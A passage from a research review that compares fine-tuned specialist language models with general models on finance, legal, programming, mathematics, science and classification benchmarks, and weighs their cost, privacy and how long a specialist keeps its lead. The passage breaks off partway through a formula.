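| Labelling commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Finding relations in company filings | 46.9 | – | 56.3 |
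| Calculations from company reports (FinQA) | 78.0 | – | 68.9 |
| Calculations over a conversation (ConvFinQA) | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five datasets where both have scores. BloombergGPT was better at finding names, but GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, scored 61.0 on that task, so financial training probably does not explain BloombergGPT's win. ChatGPT, OpenAI's weaker and cheaper model, also beat BloombergGPT on three of the five.

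The task-tuned models did much better against GPT-4, which won clearly only on the two question-answering sets, where a model has to find figures in a company report and calculate with them. Even there, GPT-4 scored well below human experts, who reached about 90%. The three sentiment tests were nearly tied. The tuned models won by nine points or more at labelling headlines and at finding names and relations. Li and colleagues suggest that the training behind chat models does not teach this kind of structured labelling.

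Prompting made a large difference, as it did in medicine. GPT-4 scored 68.8% on FinQA when asked a plain question, about the same as the tuned model's 68.9%, and took the lead only when the prompt asked it to reason before answering. The tuned models' results also depended heavily on their training data. The winning name-finder, an older statistical method, scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements but 17.2 after training on a general dataset.

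BloombergGPT's loss to GPT-4 is weak evidence about whether financial training helps, because GPT-4 was probably much larger, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size. But within months of BloombergGPT's announcement, buyers could get better results on most of these tasks from a general model. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents a cheaper open-source approach, estimates that training BloombergGPT took 0.65 million graphics processor (GPU) hours and cost about $2.67 million.

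### Finance models since BloombergGPT

Later developers mostly fine-tuned general models. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) describes five finance models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, made from open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The largest took about 10,000 GPU hours, a sixty-fifth of the estimate for BloombergGPT, and one of the smallest took 640. Faster chips account for some of the difference from BloombergGPT. Only 54% of the training examples were financial, and the rest included translation and general text to limit forgetting.

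Caillaut and colleagues report that their specialised models consistently outperform the original models on financial tasks, with little loss on other tasks. They also note that earlier specialised models "often become obsolete" soon after a new generation of general models appears, and that adaptation may get harder as the base models improve.

Researchers who did not build the specialist models have reported less favourable results for them. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested whether models can find errors in 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese. The errors ranged from impossible dates to a growth rate in the text that contradicts a later table. A model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

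| Model | Type | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Finance model made from Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 9.9 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B | Finance model made from Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | General, one generation newer | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | General, one generation newer | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | General | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned to find errors | Tuned on this task | 53.9 |
| People | – | 63.6 |

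Both finance models started from the same general model, and their developers trained them on financial work other than finding errors. One got better at finding errors and the other got worse, so the training evidently did not carry over reliably. Qwen3-8B, the next general model of about the same size, scored far above both. Much of its advantage came from its reasoning mode, since it scored only 17.4 with reasoning switched off.

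Tuning on the task itself worked much better. It raised Qwen3-14B's score by 10.7 points, past GPT-4o's, and changed its scores on five other kinds of financial task by about two points or less. The gain may be partly artificial because GPT-4o inserted the errors into the documents, and He and colleagues made the training examples with the same process. The tuned model may therefore have learned patterns in GPT-4o's errors as well as how to review a document. He and colleagues also ran these tests in 2025, and today's general models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

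General models came out ahead on two other benchmarks from 2026. In *BizFinBench.v2*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 28,860 questions drawn from real requests on financial platforms. GPT-5 scored 61.5%, well below the 84.8% they consider necessary for business use. The best finance model scored 35.7%, 5.6 points lower than Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. *RealFin* (2026) uses professional exam questions and removes a necessary condition from some of them. General models did best overall and finance models worst. However, one finance model, DianJin-R1-32B, scored 88.3% on the altered English questions for investment analysts, close to the 89.6% of the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

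Investors care about predictions, which exam questions with known answers don't test. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the management discussion from 45,964 quarterly company reports and asked each to score how the share price would move relative to the market. They calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the actual returns among companies whose reports reached the market on the same day.

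On average, the five finance models were slightly better than the eight general ones at ranking returns on the day the market first reacted, even though the finance models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and two of the general ones had 32 billion. The two groups did not differ reliably for the following day, and the best individual results came from general Qwen models. But all the models were weak. The general Qwen3-32B reached a correlation of about 0.07 from the text alone.

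Samaya AI, which builds software for investment research, has the clearest recent win for a specialist system. The company wrote a benchmark of 220 research requests and 11,543 pass-or-fail criteria, and three language models vote on whether an answer meets each criterion. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Samaya's system met 56.0% of the criteria, while Claude Fable 5, the best general model, met 49.2% at about 2.2 times the cost. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, met 46.4%.

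Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the software a model uses to search and calculate, so the result is weak evidence that specialised weights help. Samaya also had an advantage over its rivals, because its experts wrote more than 4,500 requests and the company kept about 4,300 of them for its own development. A system improved on those requests should do well on 220 more from the same writers.

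### Legal models

Evidence about legal specialist models is limited. Most published scores for commercial models such as Thomson and Tenet come from their developers, and most independent comparisons use small open models and Chinese legal tasks.

LegalOne is the best example of a legal model with published scores and a later outside test. *LegalOne* (2026) describes three versions built from Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest clearly beat the general Qwen3 model of the same size and performed about as well as the 8-billion version. The developers say the largest surpassed far bigger general models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, in several respects. They left other legal models out of the comparison because those lagged so far behind general ones.

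Four months later, *LexRubric* (2026) tested LegalOne-8B alongside other legal models and general models on open-ended Chinese legal tasks, such as answering a client's question. LegalOne-8B was the best legal model, meeting 65.14% of the grading criteria, and it beat several general models. The strongest general models did better than most of the legal ones. The paper gives good reasons not to attribute this to specialisation, since most of the legal models were older and smaller. Two of them, from the SaulLM family, were also built mainly for other languages and legal systems.

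On another Chinese benchmark, two legal models built on outdated base models averaged 0.37 and 0.45 out of 1, while the general Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 0.75 (*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). A newly tuned legal model from the same paper beat Gemini on the part that tests knowledge of the law, by 0.689 to 0.644. Legal training therefore still seems to help when the base model is recent, mainly where an answer has to refer to the right law.

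*PoliLegalLM* (2026) makes a similar case for a 30-billion-parameter model trained for Chinese political and legal work. The model scored 60.95 on the public test LawBench, a small lead over the 59.74 scored by Qwen3-235B, a general model with almost eight times as many parameters. It came close to the best general models on a second public test, LexEval, and ranked first on a third test, which its developers had made themselves.

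The commercial evidence looks no stronger. Thomson finished slightly behind Claude Opus 4.8 on legal research when both had the same tools, and Harvey's figures for Tenet come from Harvey's own benchmark. Independent researchers could use public tests instead. Chen and colleagues already use LegalBench, whose 162 subtasks include spotting legal issues and applying rules, and LEXam, which draws on 340 law-school exams. Running Thomson and its Qwen base model on them would show what the legal training added.

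### OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Contestants in 2024 had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. Most problems are divided into subtasks of increasing difficulty, which are scored separately. OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi, which *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes.

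OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning of its general reasoning model, o1, with an emphasis on hard programming problems. This taught the model to write better programs in C++, the contest's main language, and to run and correct them. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs, and separate software chose which ones to submit.

The selection software tested every candidate program on 256 model-generated inputs. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them, because submitting two programs that behave the same way wastes an attempt. It then scored each program with a trained scoring function, subtracting penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the contest's public examples. Each group's score was the average of its programs' scores, and that score dropped each time the system submitted a program from the group. OpenAI chose the size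 of these penalties by simulating earlier Olympiads.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Picking 50 programs at random would have earned about 156. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written gold-level programs during the contest, but the rules for choosing which ones to submit recovered only about a quarter of the points that random selection would have lost.

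OpenAI later ran o3, its next general reasoning model, on the same six problems. For each one, it generated about 1,000 attempts at the whole problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had reasoned longest, without subtask prompts, groups or tuned penalties. The model scored 395.64. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared that program's answers with the solution's.

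Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show how much each part of the specialised system contributed.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra coding training | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| Full o1-ioi system | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training added 134 points, and the selection software added 407, about three times as much. The full system scored 510 points below o3.

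This comparison is one of the cleanest examples of a general model overtaking a specialist, because OpenAI built both systems and tested them on the same problems. However, OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, although the model's training data ended before the contest took place and a search found no sign of the problems in that data. OpenAI also trained o3 with far more computing power, and general reasoning models are trained heavily on programming. The result shows that contest-specific engineering lost its value, but not that programming skill appeared without training in programming.

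Software that selects among a model's answers can still help a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model from OpenAI. Their method also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups.

### Coding models inside general product lines

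Developers of general models also sell versions tuned for programming. Epoch AI's September 2026 data include scores for several of these on its general index, the ECI. The table compares four coding models with general models from about the same time.

| Coding model | ECI | General model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B (November 2023) | 95.6 | Yi-34B (November 2023) | 117.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (September 2024) | 119.2 | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 129.1 |
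| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (June 2026) | 150.5 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.0 |

The older coding models scored far below the general ones. The 2024 pair exaggerates the difference because Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as the coding model, and their margins of error overlap slightly. The 2023 models are closer in size but come from different companies. The ECI measures much more than programming, so neither result shows that the coding models were bad at it.

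By 2026 the gap had closed. GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest score of any model on the index when it came out, though its lead over GPT-5.2 Pro was well within the error, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it four weeks later. Kimi K2.7 Code is statistically indistinguishable from its general predecessor. One possible reason is that developers now make coding versions from finished general models and try to preserve their other abilities. Another is that the index relies heavily on programming and mathematics, so training on code raises scores directly. In either case, coding specialists and general models from the largest developers have become hard to tell apart.

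Companies that make programming tools also train their own models, but independent scores for these models are scarce. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, but the index does not include Composer 2, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5. It therefore cannot show whether Cursor's training improved or worsened the model's performance.

### Olympiad mathematics

In mathematics, general models replaced the specialised Olympiad systems within a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry. After people translated the problems into formal language, the two systems solved four of the six and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to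 three days, whereas contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours.

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limit. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it earned 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model reached the same score.

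The two scores come from different problems, so the seven-point difference is not a precise measure of progress. Gemini's working without human translators and within the time limit is more convincing evidence. Google had given the 2025 Gemini extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems, so it was not an ordinary general model. AlphaProof still had the advantage that software could confirm its proofs, whereas Gemini's needed human graders.

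### Laboratory science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE) tests 28 models on 1,116 questions about chemistry, biology and materials science. Many require the model to read evidence from a real experiment, such as a spectrum, microscope image or gel, and to draw only the conclusions that the evidence supports. The four science specialists averaged 25.0%, and the 24 general models averaged 37.3%. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

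The averages are a poor guide to the effect of scientific training. All four specialists belong to the Intern family, because few other science models can read images well enough to take the test. Two of them have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and the larger scored 29.0%, ahead of several general models. The general group includes some of the strongest models available, several running at their highest reasoning settings. According to the paper, the comparison does not separate specialisation from size, training or settings.

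SEE might allow a better comparison if it included Alibaba's general Qwen 3.5 models, none of which are among its 24 general models. The two Intern models have the same parameter counts as two Qwen 3.5 models, which suggests that they may share a starting point. If the Intern models do come from Qwen 3.5, comparing the two families would show fairly directly whether the scientific training helped.

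The models' errors may help explain why specialist training might not help much. The researchers classified each model's mistakes and found that the most common cause was misreading an image, with a median share of 33.4%. The next was letting familiar knowledge override what the image showed, at 21.5%. Training on more scientific papers might add knowledge without preventing a model from misreading the scale of a graph, and the added knowledge could even make the second mistake worse.

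The researchers gave 11 general models web search, and ten of those models could also run code. All 11 scored higher with tools. Qwen3.8 Flash improved most, from 36.6% to 45.5%. That gain is about as large as many gains from fine-tuning and required no training, though small differences between the test setups may account for some of it.

### Where the fields agree

In both finance and programming, a specialist has been tested on the same problems as the model it was built from and a newer general model. These tests allow a direct comparison between the gain from specialising and the gain from waiting for a newer general model.

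| Test | Starting model | Gain from training in the field | Gain from the newer general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in financial documents (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | −6.7 (Fin-R1) and +6.0 (Dianjin-R1-7B) | +30.1 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Codeforces rating | o1 | +134 from training, +541 with selection software | +1,051 (o3) |

In both cases, the next general model gained far more than the specialist. Both tests coincided with general models' shift to stronger reasoning, which probably made the gap unusually wide. The medical comparison between Llama 2, Meditron and Yi showed the same pattern, but with a much smaller difference.

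Specialisation looks better as a substitute for size. The smallest LegalOne model matched a general model almost five times as large, PoliLegalLM slightly beat one almost eight times as large, and a 14-billion-parameter model tuned to find financial errors beat GPT-4o. Most of these results come from developers testing their own models, and the general models they were compared with were from the same generation or older. The results suggest that a specialist can cheaply match a current general model, even if it seldom stays ahead of the next one.

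Most comparisons outside medicine also test specialists well after their release. Benchmarks take time to write, and by the time one is ready, the specialists available to download may be a generation old, while the general models are the developers' latest releases. Both *LexRubric* and *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* attribute much of the legal models' poor performance to old base models or early release dates. Their results are a reason for caution if an organisation plans to train a specialist once and keep it, but they are less relevant if it retrains on each new open model.

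## Where do small fine-tuned models still win?

Small models tuned for one narrow task still beat newer general models in some settings, though models specialised in a whole field seldom stay ahead of them. Tuned models do best when the right answer depends on unwritten labelling conventions, or when the task involves images that general models interpret poorly. Even when they are less accurate, they can be the better choice because they cost little to run and work on an organisation's own computers.

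### Fixed categories and strict formats

Companies that check files for leaked passwords or patient records must sort each document into fixed categories. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes Beam, a model for this task. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 27B with LoRA on about 78,000 labelled examples, more than half of them written by GPT-4. The labels cover seven categories, such as medical and financial records, divided into 51 subcategories. The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents and 500 documents from public collections, which include corporate emails and descriptions of software vulnerabilities.

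| Model | 7 categories, synthetic | 51 subcategories, synthetic | 7 categories, public collections | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 95.0% | 48.2% | 93.8% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, untuned | 86.3% | 19.0% | 86.6% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 23.0% | 86.4% | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 11.6% | 65.8% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 14 |

On the seven categories, Beam beat the commercial models by 15 to 20 points. The untuned Qwen model also beat them, by at least six points, so tuning accounts for only 8.7 points of the lead. Tuning helped far more on the 51 subcategories, raising accuracy by 29.2 points. The general models often made up labels. GPT-5, for example, gave the label "credentials.aws_access_key_id", a sensible name that is not in the scheme. Most of the gain from tuning therefore came from keeping to the scheme, which fine-tuning teaches easily.

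On the public collections, Beam's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrank to 7.4 points. Even that probably overstates its advantage, because five of the six collections appear to have supplied documents for Beam's training. Dobrovolskyi kept the sixth, a set of medical transcriptions, out of the training data. Beam scored 82% on it, wrongly labelling 18 transcriptions as personal information, while every general model in the test scored 100%.

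The set-up also favoured Beam. Every model got the prompt that Beam had seen throughout its training. The general models got no worked examples, and their output wasn't restricted to the listed labels. They marked between 22% and 63% of the safe synthetic documents as sensitive, against 2% for Beam. A few lines in the prompt about what counts as safe, such as a tutorial with a placeholder password, might have prevented many of these false alarms. Dobrovolskyi acknowledges that better prompts could have narrowed the gap. The commercial models all date from 2025, so a current one with a careful prompt could plausibly close much of it.

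In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested how much of fine-tuned models' advantage remains when the competing model can't invent labels. They took 24 recent papers on language processing and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe. Jev reads a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, then returns a probability for each answer, with no training on the task. They wrote the questions from each paper's label definitions and kept its test data and scoring rule.

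Jev matched or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only four of the 38 where the original researchers had trained their model on the task's labels. It succeeded on five of the six test sets with two possible answers and on none of the five with more than 300. Three rival decision models, including one from OpenAI, showed mostly the same pattern.

Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls to conventions that aren't clear from the label names. In one dataset of hateful posts, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. A stronger general model would probably make the same mistake, because the prompt doesn't explain how the annotators used the label. But unstated conventions may explain only part of the gap. Adding sentences that spelled them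 out raised Jev's scores by 2.5 points, while a full set of optimised questions added 14.4.

A model can learn such habits from labelled examples without any change to its weights. With 500 training examples and a separate validation set, Šuppa and Kopčan used software to rewrite Jev's questions and adjust its probabilities. This closed a median of 72% of the gap to the original model, at a typical cost of $1.66 per search. Fine-tuning the open Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA on the same examples closed 97%. If Jev scored 60 on a task and the original model 80, closing 72% of the gap would mean a score of 74.4, and closing 97% would mean 79.4.

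This is the best recent evidence that fine-tuning still wins on fixed categories, because the competing models were current and carefully prompted. However, the decision models are not the strongest general models, and one of the strongest might close more of the gap with the same 500 examples.

### Labelling at large volume

Researchers who study wars and terrorism often need to label hundreds of thousands of news reports. Many use encoders, small models that read a text and output a score for each label instead of writing an answer. ConfliBERT is an encoder pretrained on 33 million tokens of text about armed conflict. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) asked whether that pretraining was necessary, or whether it would be enough to fine-tune ModernBERT, a general encoder with far broader pretraining, on the task.

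The task was to assign incidents in the Global Terrorism Database to one or more of nine attack types. Meher trained on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 and tested on 37,709 later ones. ConfliBERT identified exactly the right types for 79.3% of the test incidents, and the tuned ModernBERT did so for 75.5%. The table gives F1 scores for six of the nine types.

| Type of attack | Share of test labels | ConfliBERT | Tuned ModernBERT |
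|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Kidnapping | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Assassination | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Barricade incident | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Hijacking | 0.4% | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Meher concludes that pretraining on a field's text helps mostly with rare categories, where there are too few labelled examples for a model to learn the distinction from them alone. Assassinations are an exception. They are fairly common, yet ConfliBERT found 483 more of them than ModernBERT did, a difference that anyone studying political killings would notice. For the three rarest types combined, it found 191 more incidents.

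Meher also argues that the advantage of field-specific pretraining is shrinking. BERT, the general encoder available when ConfliBERT's developers started, was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. ModernBERT was trained on two trillion, about 600 times as many, including a good deal of text about armed conflict. The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't measure the trend because it includes no fine-tuned version of the older BERT. It does show that a field-specific model can still outperform a general one trained on far more text.

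Meher then gave 2,000 of the incidents to hosted general models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 65.9% right, Claude Haiku 4.5 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 56.5%, while the tuned ModernBERT got 75.8%. These were the cheaper models of early 2026, not the strongest, and their prompt listed the nine categories without examples. Gemini matched the tuned models on bombings, which are easy to recognise from words such as "explosion". All three general models had F1 scores below 0.1 on the category "Unknown", against more than 0.6 for the tuned encoders. The boundaries of this leftover category depend on the database's human coders, which makes them another unstated convention. A few labelled examples in the prompt would probably help.

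*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reached a similar result on four standard tests, which included classifying film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic. Fine-tuned encoders matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when the general models' prompts included examples. The encoders were also faster and cheaper.

The price difference is small for most organisations at this scale. Fine-tuning ModernBERT took about four hours on one GPU, which Meher prices at $5 to $15. One pass over 170,623 reports with Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $45. Meher estimates that a whole project would cost five to 20 times that, or up to about $900, because developing a prompt takes many passes. Labelled examples are usually the larger expense, but in this case they came free with the database.

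Speed made more difference. A consumer MacBook ran the tuned model on all 37,709 test incidents in 5.5 minutes. At that rate, 170,000 incidents would take about 25 minutes. Meher estimates that one hosted model would take 14 hours with ten requests running at a time, though a user with a higher request limit could run more at once.

For longer documents, the running cost depends on how heavily the hardware is used. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compares Olava Extract, a small model trained for contracts, with leading general models on the cost of extracting terms from 24 contracts.

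| Model | Cost per contract | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract, all contracts at once | $0.018 | 314 seconds |
| Olava Extract, one at a time | $0.147 | 132 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.149 | 100 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $0.187 | 93 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.258 | 100 seconds |

Olava Extract was eight to 14 times cheaper when it processed all the contracts together. When it processed them one at a time, it cost about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the owner pays for the GPU by the hour even when it does little work. It was slower per contract in both cases. A law firm with a few contracts a day would gain little from such a model, while a company with a backlog of 100,000 could save a lot. This comparison would change if general models became cheaper, but not if they only became more capable.

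### Cost for a given quality

MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open Gemma 3 models, shows how much money a small specialist model can save and what it gives up. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* that computing costs for the most expensive model in their comparison were 500 times those for MedGemma 4B. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the task. The table gives F1 averaged over five conditions for chest X-rays and accuracy for the other rows, all in percent.

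| Task | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 52.4 | 64.1 | 93.9 |
| Expert-level questions (MedXpertQA, text) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 43.1 |
| Tissue samples | 37.1 | 69.8 | 42.7 |
| Retina photographs | 14.4 | 64.9 | 27.7 |
| Skin conditions | 52.5 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 32.6 | 48.1 | 37.0 |

MedGemma 4B is cheaper and more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, on tissue samples, retina photographs and chest X-rays. On written questions, it scores about 30 points lower, so it is not a cheap substitute there. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma does better, scoring 86.2% on MedQA, but still trails Gemini 2.5 Pro.

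MedGemma's image results are among the clearest wins for specialised weights, because Gemma 3 has the same architecture and did far worse on the same tasks. The tissue, retina and skin results need some caution, since those tests are Google's own collections and MedGemma had trained on other images from some of the same sources. It still led by 11 points on the CheXpert X-rays, which played no part in its development. The comparison also gave the models no worked examples, and the general models in it date from 2025.

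A newer general model might read medical images much better, but progress probably depends on access to training images. MedGemma's training data included about 32.5 million pairs of tissue images and captions from Google's internal collection, along with unpublished retina and skin photographs. A rival developer can't gather such data from the web. Google could add the same data to Gemini, and then the small model's only advantage would be its lower cost.

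MedGemma also helps developers who have little data of their own. Sellergren and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B on three new image tasks. MedGemma generally did better, most noticeably when trained on only 10% of the examples. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, Gemma 3 learned only to give the most common answer, while MedGemma learned to tell the cases apart. This matches Meher's finding that training on a field's material helps most where labelled examples are scarce.

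### Less-covered languages

General models learn mostly from English text, so extra training might help in a field such as German medicine. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) extracted 7.3 million medical documents from a large collection of German web pages and continued pretraining three open models on them. They then blended each model's weights with those of the original to restore its ability to follow instructions, which such training tends to damage. The table gives the average accuracy on four German sets of medical exam questions.

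| Model | Original | After medical training and blending | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.5% | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 65.3% | +6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 74.9% | +3.0 |

To check how much of the gain came from medical text, Doll and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the same amount of unfiltered German text, less than 1% of which was medical. After blending, that copy scored 62.9%, so more than half of the 6.2-point gain came from extra German or from further training in general. The exact share is uncertain because the scores have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

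In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of the models' answers to medical questions. The original Qwen2.5 7B beat Mistral Small 24B in 9% of the comparisons, and the medical version beat it in 31%. That is a large improvement, but the small specialist still lost more than half the time to a general model about three times its size. The medical version of Mistral Small also lost to the original Mistral Small, despite scoring higher on exams.

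The training had mixed side effects on the 7-billion-parameter models. They invented facts less often and were less overconfident, but their answers became longer. The medical Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 for the original, while Qwen did not have this problem. Typos became rarer in Qwen's answers and more common in Mistral's. A hospital would have had to test the two base models to find out which was suitable.

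This is a weak case for specialists on quality alone. Doll and colleagues tested no leading commercial model, used machine-translated questions, and started from models that are now old. Switching from Mistral 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, without any medical training, raised the average score by 9.3 points, more than medical training added to either model. German is also well represented, as the third-largest language in the web collection they used. Less common languages might benefit more from extra training text, but less of it is available.

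### Privacy, offline use and speed

Doll and colleagues kept their models small because data-protection rules make hosted services impractical for German hospitals. According to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), hospitals in many countries do not let staff use external language models with clinical data. *CardioLM* (2026), which describes small models for cardiology, notes that European hospitals often have to process patient data on their own computers. Such hospitals cannot use the strongest general models, however good they become, so their alternative to a small specialist is the best open-weight model that fits on their hardware.

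Bugs, wrong settings and stored logs can leak patient data even when a hospital runs a model locally, so the hospital is responsible for securing the system.

*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares a local model with a hosted one at reading head scan reports and labelling any bleeding inside the skull as recent, older or mixed. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real reports, and the team used LoRA to fine-tune Google's Gemma-3-12B on them. On 100 reports labelled by radiologists, the tuned model reached an F1 score of 0.845, compared with 0.850 for GPT-4o and 0.667 for the untuned Gemma. The team estimates that one consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory is enough for both training and running the model.

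The source of the training reports mattered more than the training method. When Mansuri and colleagues trained on reports that GPT-4o had generated from a few real examples, the tuned model scored 0.645, slightly below the untuned one. A hospital that wants to avoid training on real records may therefore gain nothing from tuning.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. It also supplied the training labels, so the tuned model had little chance of beating it. The test set is small, with only five or six positive cases for two of the four types of bleeding. A newer general model might label the reports better, but the hospital could use that model to relabel the training reports and tune again. The method does require an outside model to process a few thousand reports first, with the patients' details removed.

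A local model also stays the same until its owner changes it. Developers update and retire hosted models, and a hospital may have to repeat its safety checks each time. Mansuri et al. and Sellergren et al. both give a fixed version as one reason to prefer a model like theirs.

All of these benefits come from having the weights on site, so a general open-weight model offers them too. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) evaluates models for Canadian emergency departments to run themselves. In August 2023 Alberta's public health service told its staff not to enter confidential information into unapproved AI tools, and some rural departments lack a reliable internet connection. The paper tests nine general and eight medical models, all small enough for a single GPU, on medical questions and research abstracts.

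The general models did better. Microsoft's Phi-3-small scored 63.9% on MedQA, and the best medical model scored 57.2%. That medical model is a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which scored 59.7% without the medical training, so the training seems to have hurt slightly. But the comparison makes specialists look weaker than they are, because some of the medical models were built for other jobs, such as simplifying text or finding medical terms in Chinese. The tests also used exam questions and published abstracts instead of emergency notes. The team recommends fine-tuning on real notes, which are full of shorthand such as "R/O STEMI" (rule out a type of heart attack). A department that followed this advice would tune a strong general model on its own records instead of downloading a medical one.

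Emergency work also needs quick answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a sepsis warning should take no more than half a second, but they did not measure response times. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) gives timings for a simpler task, identifying relationships between the people and things named in a text. Tuned models with 3 billion parameters took about 45 milliseconds per extraction on one consumer GPU. A 360-million-parameter model would take about 120 milliseconds on an ordinary CPU without a GPU, by the paper's estimate. In Dobrovolskyi's tests, hosted general models took 6 to 24 seconds per document, though the documents were probably longer and the hosted models may have reasoned before answering.

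Most of this speed comes from the model's small size, and a general model of the same size would run just as fast. Tuning matters when the small general model is not accurate enough for the task, as with the head-scan reports. If a later small general model is accurate enough without tuning, the hospital can switch to it and keep the privacy and speed.

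## How long does a specialist's lead last, and when does it pay?

Most specialists that beat general models today will lose their lead as general models improve. Training one can still be worthwhile if it saves enough money or prevents enough errors before then. Two short calculations give rough estimates of how long the lead lasts and how many requests it takes to repay the training cost.

### Converting a lead into months

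In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, the log-odds of a score, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), rise in a straight line with capability. If the specialist scores s and the best general model scores g on the same test, the general model has to gain [logit(s) − logit(g)] / α capability units to draw level, where α is the test's slope. If general models gain r units a year, the lead in years is

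T = [logit(s) − logit(g)] / (α·r)

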